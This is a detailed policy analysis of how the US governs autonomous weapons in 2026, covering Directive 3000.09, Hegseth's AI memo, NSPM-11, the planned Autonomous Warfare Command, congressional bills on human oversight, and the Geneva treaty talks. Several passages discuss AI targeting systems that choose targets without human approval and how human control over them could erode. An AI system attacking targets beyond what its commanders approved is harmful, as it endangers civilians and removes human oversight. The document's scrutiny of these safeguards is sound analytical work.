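Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying them. This interpretation seems to read too much into the text, which describes how such a weapon can be authorised, not whether any has been. The lack of any reported approval is better support for the conclusion.

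### Outside the directive's reach

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it would not cover a CIA drone. This does not affect the strikes that CENTCOM announced, but an operation moved to the CIA would no longer be subject to the directive's review.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, a gap more relevant to Iran. This exclusion probably covers the Maven targeting software, so no senior official would have to examine the program that finds a semi-autonomous drone's targets. NOTUS reports more broadly that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI. That is true of software like Maven, but AI inside a weapon does have to pass the directive's tests.

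The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, and a successor can approve another. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that version "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons, though it accepted that the department was serious about having a policy. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to field these weapons by clarifying the review. Senator Kelly's amendment is one of several attempts to put some of the rules into law.

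### Hegseth's January memo

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, Hegseth set out the administration's approach in an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memo's seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

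The memo's public text mentions neither the requirement for appropriate human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, so it does not support Human Rights Watch's claim that the memo removed that requirement. A classified annex might remove it, but outsiders cannot check.

The group's concern still has some basis in the memo. Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" mainly as avoiding ideological bias and suppliers' limits on lawful use. His definition does not mention supervising weapons. He then told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. That guidance includes the ethical principles the directive relies on, one of which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An official could follow the order without changing that wording, but the memo gives no reason to keep it.

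Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes testing and certification. He may have meant whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of test ranges, or the tests themselves. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he meant the tests themselves.

The most practical change was a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement, so the memo, taken literally, would let the board waive the senior review without the deputy secretary's agreement. The research chief, who sets up the board, is also one of the three people who must approve a weapon before development. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive has its own waiver procedure, which a general memo does not displace. There is no public record of the board trying to waive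 the review.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and required annual reviews after that. Previous updates had come years apart, with a limited one in 2017 and a fuller one in 2023.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and required agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

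The White House is more careful about testing than Hegseth's memo. It calls for rigorous testing and evaluation, and wants AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition better fits a person who supervises the system and can intervene (on the loop) than one who must approve each action (in the loop).

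Under the president's instruction, the update to Directive 3000.09 should ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The instruction does not mention the standard of human judgment, either to keep it or to drop it. Respecting the chain of command is a different requirement, because a drone that chose its own target under a general's lawful order would arguably meet it. The phrase may also be meant for suppliers as much as machines. In the same memorandum, issued a few months after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the president forbids any company to have the power to disable or restrict an AI system on which troops depend.

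A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and put six questions to the Pentagon, with answers due by 26 June. Several concerned friendly fire. He worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians, so that the ally would stop American forces from using its bases. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

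Gallego's six questions are good, and the last was pointed, given how far Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection staff. But in none of them did Gallego ask whether a person must choose or approve each target. He came closest in his introduction, where he asked what safeguards would exist if the revision limited people's ability to exercise judgment. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him later in June, and no answer appears to have become public since.

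By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published the revised directive, and no news outlet seems to have reported that it had issued one. The simplest explanation is that the work is late. The department might also have finished a version and kept it private, though it published the 2023 text. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by the same date, so some of the new rules may stay secret either way.

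When a revised text appears, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will probably get most of the attention, but the Pentagon could keep it unchanged and still weaken the policy. For instance, it could extend the defensive exemptions to attacks on enemy missile launchers, or let a single under secretary approve a weapon. It could also tighten the policy by limiting how long a "specific target group" remains valid after someone selects it, which would bring more drones into the review.

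### New organisations for drones

Hegseth has reorganised the offices that buy and run drones. Williams (2026) reported in early July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. The title suggests a purchasing job that reports directly to senior leadership.

Hegseth announced a much larger undertaking, the Autonomous Warfare Command, at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the military's 12th combatant command, which would put it on the same level as CENTCOM. Each armed service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

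Under the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the command would start initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress does not pass any, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. He may therefore be able to build much of the organisation without waiting for a vote.

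The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to develop and buy equipment. Under the 2023 directive, developers test weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders keep their use within the terms of the approval. Special Operations Command already does both jobs, and the new command probably would too. Combining the jobs could improve control, because the people who tested a drone would work alongside its users and could warn them about its faults. It could also weaken control, because one four-star commander would be under pressure to field drones quickly and would help decide which ones needed review.

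The senior reviewers would remain outside the command unless the revised directive moved them. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange" and does not mention human control. It also does not specify whether the command would run strikes itself or supply drones to commands such as CENTCOM.

### The case for moving faster

The administration mainly argues that the United States is in a race with its competitors. In NSPM-11, Trump wrote that competitors were developing autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and that earlier administrations had slowed American forces with bureaucracy. He also argued that AI could protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians.

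Cost is another reason for the new command. Hegseth's team calls its work on the command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which a smaller English army with longbows beat French knights. Hegseth's point was that cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons, although Vincent noted that France eventually won the war. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command was also meant to fix an acquisition system that could not keep pace with technology.

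The last two are good arguments for buying drones faster, but they have little to do with who chooses the targets. A $35,000 drone that flies to approved coordinates is just as cheap as one that picks its own target, and it needs no senior review. The race is a better argument for autonomy, at least if jamming makes supervised drones useless and an enemy is willing to field unsupervised ones.

The senior review has probably not been holding the military back, because no weapon had to go through it for at least the first several years of the policy. The review could still have caused delay if developers avoided autonomous designs because they feared the paperwork or wrongly believed that the Pentagon banned them. Clearer guidance would solve that problem without removing the review.

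## What further oversight would require

Early in the Iran war, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, did not know whether a person approved every strike. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes the chairman, Alabama Republican Mike Rogers, as saying "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it." He also said his plate was full and he was "not looking for detail like that". Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, said Congress needed much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

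Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, told NOTUS that a human was always in the loop. He may have been right, but his chairman had said that Congress lacked the detail to know. The interviews date from early March, so members may have learned more since in closed sessions.

In June, several Democratic senators introduced bills that would give Congress more information and tighten the rules. Mark Kelly's is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defence spending subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee respectively, wrote another. Coons' office summarises it in its *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff each wrote one as well.

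### A person's approval for each attack

The most direct safeguard would require a person to approve each target before a weapon attacks it. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to give service members "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. The letter cited Vice President JD Vance, who had called for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions.

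Gillibrand's bill comes close to this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), it would require a designated person for every "high-consequence" decision, with documented authority and a practical ability to override or stop the system. Those decisions include support for lethal targeting, so the rule should apply to software like Maven as well as the drones.

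The effect on a LUCAS strike would depend on when approval is required. If approval before launch is enough, the rule would change nothing for a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, though it would stop a LUCAS from searching for its own target. If approval is required in the last few minutes, an operator might notice that a bus has parked where the launcher was. But every drone would then need a camera and a working link, and the simpler version of LUCAS appears to have no camera.

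The stricter rule would make US drones more vulnerable to jamming. Suppose US forces send 20 drones after missile launchers and Iran cuts the links to eight of them. Those eight would have to turn back or come down harmlessly. At $35,000 each, they are worth $280,000, which is less than 1% of the price of a Reaper. The greater harm is that the launchers survive and may fire at a base or a ship. An enemy who knew about the rule could also protect a launcher with a jammer alone.

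Coons and Reed ask for less. Their bill would require that operators be able to monitor an AI-enabled system, detect unintended behaviour, and disengage the system or switch it off manually. This would put a person on the loop rather than in it. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo under which human oversight and a manual override would be required only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The requirement could therefore lapse, and how long it lasted would depend heavily on who set the threshold.

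The Pentagon says people already approve every strike, and it does not openly oppose human approval. It objected to letting a supplier make this a condition of a contract. Senator Rounds's worry about less scrupulous adversaries is an argument against a permanent rule. But if Wittman is right that a human is always in the loop, putting the requirement into law would not restrict what the military does today and would only prevent it from dropping human approval later.

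### Limits on area, time and type of target

Congress could instead let a drone search for targets but restrict the search. For instance, a commander might be allowed to send it after radars, but only inside a square five kilometres on a side and for no more than 20 minutes. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to finish its attack within the area and time the commander intended, but neither the directive nor Kelly's bill limits how large that area can be.

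Limits like these would make no difference to a LUCAS with fixed coordinates, but they would reduce the number of things that a drone searching for targets could attack by mistake. If its software misidentifies one lorry in 1,000, cutting the number of lorries it examines from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a mistaken attack from about 18% to about 2%. A restriction to military radars would probably help more, because an ordinary lorry does not emit a radar signal.

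Limits on the search would reduce military effectiveness most against moving targets. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can cross a five-kilometre square in under eight minutes, and a LUCAS drone might take nearly three hours to get there, so it would often search an empty square. An operator could move the square during the flight over a brief connection, whereas approving a target requires video at the right moment. Limits on the search would therefore work better under intermittent jamming than a rule requiring last-minute approval.

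Fixed numbers in a law would also become outdated, which is the problem Rounds raised when he said any policy could be out of date within six months. Congress could avoid this by requiring the Pentagon to set limits for each type of weapon and record them for each mission.

### Logs and video

Records would settle more of the argument about Iran than any other safeguard, though they cannot stop a drone that is about to hit the wrong building. Kelly's bill would require systems to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after the attack. For a LUCAS strike, these records should show whether the crew loaded coordinates or a search area, and what the operator did afterwards.

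Some of these records would take almost no effort to keep. A crew loads the mission settings on the ground, so the unit can keep a copy that survives the explosion. Images are harder to keep because the drone must transmit them before impact, and its transmissions might help the enemy find it. One still picture from the moment the drone locks on would be much easier to send than continuous video, and it would show the most important thing, which is what the drone locked on to.

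The bill requires records only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a command could say that sending images from a cheap drone was impracticable. It also sets no minimum time for keeping records and gives nobody outside the Pentagon a right to see them. A minimum matters because CENTCOM could not establish two years later whether software had helped choose the car destroyed in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

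The Pentagon would probably object on grounds of secrecy, since pictures from a drone's seeker could help Iran learn how to fool it. That is a good reason to classify the pictures, but not to discard them.

### Reports on reviews and waivers

Kelly's bill would require a report to the defence committees within a year and then every six months, until six years after the law took effect. The reports would list the autonomous weapons the Pentagon was developing or using.

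If the Pentagon classifies LUCAS as semi-autonomous, the drone would not have to appear on the list. The reports could then omit the weapon that prompted Kelly's questions in March. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well. Extending the reports to cover these weapons, with the reason for each classification, would let Congress check whether officials had classified each weapon correctly.

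Waivers are a separate problem, because the deputy secretary can exempt an urgently needed weapon from senior review. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 defence act includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. In June Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed more detailed reporting in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The reports would describe the weapon, its safeguards and the mission in unclassified form, with an optional classified annex. Such a report would have shown whether LUCAS was used in combat under a waiver.

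A week later, Barrett's revised amendment tied the rule on human judgment to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon would be able to change what Congress required of it by rewriting the directive.

Kelly also wants a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. The military would have to record cases where AI "selected or engaged targets inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement", even if no attack followed. The Minab school would arguably qualify, because Maven recommended it and the commanders meant to hit a naval base. Records of near misses might be even more useful, because if officers had to log every bad recommendation they caught, analysts could estimate how many the officers missed, which nobody outside the military can do now.

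None of this would slow a strike, and it would mainly require staff time. Congress would receive the repository's lessons in classified briefings twice a year, so the public would learn little directly. The briefings would help only if members wanted the information, and Rogers said in March that he was not looking for it.

### Independent testing

Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets "without human supervision" before forces could use it. A team playing the enemy would try to jam and deceive the weapon under realistic conditions. The director would test it again after any significant software update or change of environment, and would publish testing standards within 18 months.

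Requiring a certificate based on independent testing would be most useful for an update like Hivemind. If new software let the LUCAS drone attack targets that no officer had approved, someone outside the programme would have to test it in that mode. A LUCAS that only flew to approved coordinates would not need the certificate.

Commanders could also learn from good tests how often the drone would attack the wrong thing, though low error rates take a lot of testing to establish. If the software examines 3,000 lorries and misidentifies none, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000. The result holds only for lorries and surroundings like those in the test. A desert trial would not show how the drone behaves in a town, and a software update could invalidate the result.

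Testers could do much of this with recorded images, which are far cheaper than flights. The larger drawback for the military is delay, because developers can change a drone's software within a week and a careful test might take much longer. The clearest objection comes from Hegseth's January memo, in which he complained about "blockers" in testing and certification.

The testing office may also lack the staff and money to do the work. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) found that the Pentagon had halved the office's staff, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If Congress gave the office this job without restoring its staff, reviews would probably be delayed or superficial.

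### Kelly's amendment and the 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of these ideas in its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. It approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

Kelly voted against the bill even though it included his provision. He objected to its $1.15 trillion price and to the administration's lack of transparency about the war, and said, "We cannot write them another blank check" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer).

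Liang traces most of the provision's text to the Coons–Reed bill and substantial portions to the bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, though news reports often call the provision Kelly's amendment. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provision. Its central sentence requires the Pentagon to design and use autonomous and AI systems so that the people in charge of them can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" when the military uses force.

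Kelly's original bill defines that responsibility as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". The definition has three parts:

- understanding the weapon's operational context, through training and through the way engineers design and test it
- being able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", so that a human is responsible "when appropriate given system design"
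- ensuring that the weapon's use complies with US and international law

The committee's text would also prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it. It would write the Pentagon's existing senior review into law, require the incident repository, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

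O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. That seems too strong, because the text requires that people be able to exercise responsibility, not that they approve each target. Kelly's original bill sets out how the Pentagon can certify a weapon that works without human supervision, which would be pointless if the bill banned such weapons. If it had been law in March, the answer to Kelly's question about whether a human has to make the final decision to strike would still have been no.

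Liang's reading is closer to the text. According to Liang, the committee stressed human judgment while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In practice, the provision would mainly stop the Pentagon from abolishing the standard or the review on its own.

The wording of Kelly's bill on jamming is also weak. It calls for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an enemy jams a system, but an operator cannot manually control a distant drone without a working link. A more realistic fail-safe would be to program the drone to abandon the attack if it loses the link. The bill does not require this, and the phrase "when appropriate given system design" would probably exempt a drone built to continue alone.

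In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong guardrails in the final NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The committee's framework nominally covers all three. The Brennan Center had gone further in March, when it wanted Congress to restrict the use of autonomous weapons, require testing before and during use, and make the Pentagon disclose its AI spending and its systems' known failures.

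The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. According to Liang, it tells the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind as the Senate committee's bill, but with less detail and more deference to the department.

By December the full House had passed a bill, and negotiators were merging it with the Senate committee's draft (Anadolu Agency, *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan*, 2026). The compromise text, dated 8 December, is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Early coverage by Carter (*What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, 2026) led with the spending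 total. No news report seems to have confirmed that the compromise keeps the Senate's framework. On 9 December the bill was not yet law, because both chambers still had to approve it and send it to Trump.

### The appearance of control

Even if the framework survives, it may change little in a command post. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that writing Directive 3000.09 into law was necessary because otherwise officials could reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it. But Tsotniashvili said that without ways to hold people accountable, the provision might preserve "the appearance of human control while the substance of it continues to erode".

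Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones that reach their targets within the same five minutes. The operator has a screen and a stop button for each drone, so the system arguably meets the "ability" requirement. But the operator has an average of only six seconds per drone, which is too little time to tell a launcher from a lorry.

Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University who supports the amendment, accepted that "human oversight" is hard to define. Some people argue that engineers can build the checks into the weapon. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, said that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine the outcome. If so, a law that covers only operators applies to the wrong people, or at least to too few of them.

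Tsotniashvili's criticism is slightly unfair to Kelly's original bill, which includes some of the measures he wants. The bill would let operators report problems with a weapon without fear of reprisal and require the Pentagon to test regularly whether they could still identify targets by hand. It would also create a permanent office for preventing and investigating civilian harm. The Senate committee separately adopted a proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for a study of how AI affects essential combat skills.

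These measures should make it more likely that someone who can stop an attack knows when to do so. But Kelly's bill specifies no penalty for breaking its rules, no minimum time for a decision, and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. Such a limit would be easy to check and would address the criticism directly, but large swarms would then need more operators, which the software is meant to avoid.

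### Suppliers as a check

Companies can refuse to sell AI for some purposes, as Anthropic tried to do. The military had reportedly used the company's model, Claude, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Brennan Center, Anthropic then asked for limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On 27 February, the Pentagon rejected those limits and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. The designation became official on 5 March.

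Despite the refusal, US forces reportedly used Claude with Maven to plan strikes on Iran, even after officials had announced a ban on Anthropic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by NOTUS. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's conditions, which allowed software that helps people choose targets.

As far as anyone outside the military can tell, those conditions would not have stopped a LUCAS strike either, because no public report seems to describe Claude running on the drone. SpektreWorks, which builds LUCAS, and Shield AI, which is adding the swarm software, have more direct influence over the drone. Shield AI could decline to write a function that lets it attack targets no officer has approved.

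A supplier's refusal works only if its competitors refuse too. OpenAI accepted the condition "any lawful use", which Human Rights Watch describes as a new requirement from the US government. That condition offers little protection against autonomous weapons, because US law does not ban them. Suppliers also lose control of what they have already sold, as Nvidia did with the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

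The Pentagon also has a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight. A supplier might use the same power to block a justified operation or to win better terms. The Brennan Center, although critical of the Pentagon, also worries about the military's dependence on private firms, whose secret software it may be unable to inspect. These concerns are reasons for Congress to make the rules.

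Anthropic's refusal may have helped bring such rules closer, and the dispute has so far had a clearer effect on legislation than on any weapon. When Coons and Reed introduced their bill, they said it followed Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" companies that insisted on safeguards (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026)).

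Anthropic challenged the designation, arguing among other things that it violated due process and the First Amendment. Liang's account of the dispute, published in the summer, mentions no settlement, and it is unclear where the case stood in December.

### Treaty talks in Geneva and an understanding with China

A treaty could in principle answer the objection that American restraint would help America's enemies, because the same limits would apply to them. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians and fighters indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

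In early September, members of the autonomous weapons talks were deciding whether to agree on a document that could lead to international rules on these weapons. Three diplomats said that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

A larger conference ended on November 21. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s report.

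That summary attributes the weak result to Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute it to the United States as well, which fits the diplomats' account from September.

A stronger result would not have changed the strikes on Iran, and it might not affect future ones. The United States could stay outside a treaty, as it has with the International Criminal Court. Inspectors would also find it hard to verify compliance, since two drones can look identical while only one has software that chooses targets. A treaty might still affect US operations through America's partners. If a country that joined CENTCOM's drone task force had ratified a ban, its troops could not lawfully help launch a weapon the ban prohibited.

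After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always have a part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account referred more broadly to keeping AI under human control.

Bessent's version would be easy to satisfy even if it were put in writing, because an officer who marks out thirty kilometres of desert and tells a drone to attack any radar inside it has taken part in the decision. The two governments would need to agree on whether a person must choose the particular target, and on how either side could check.
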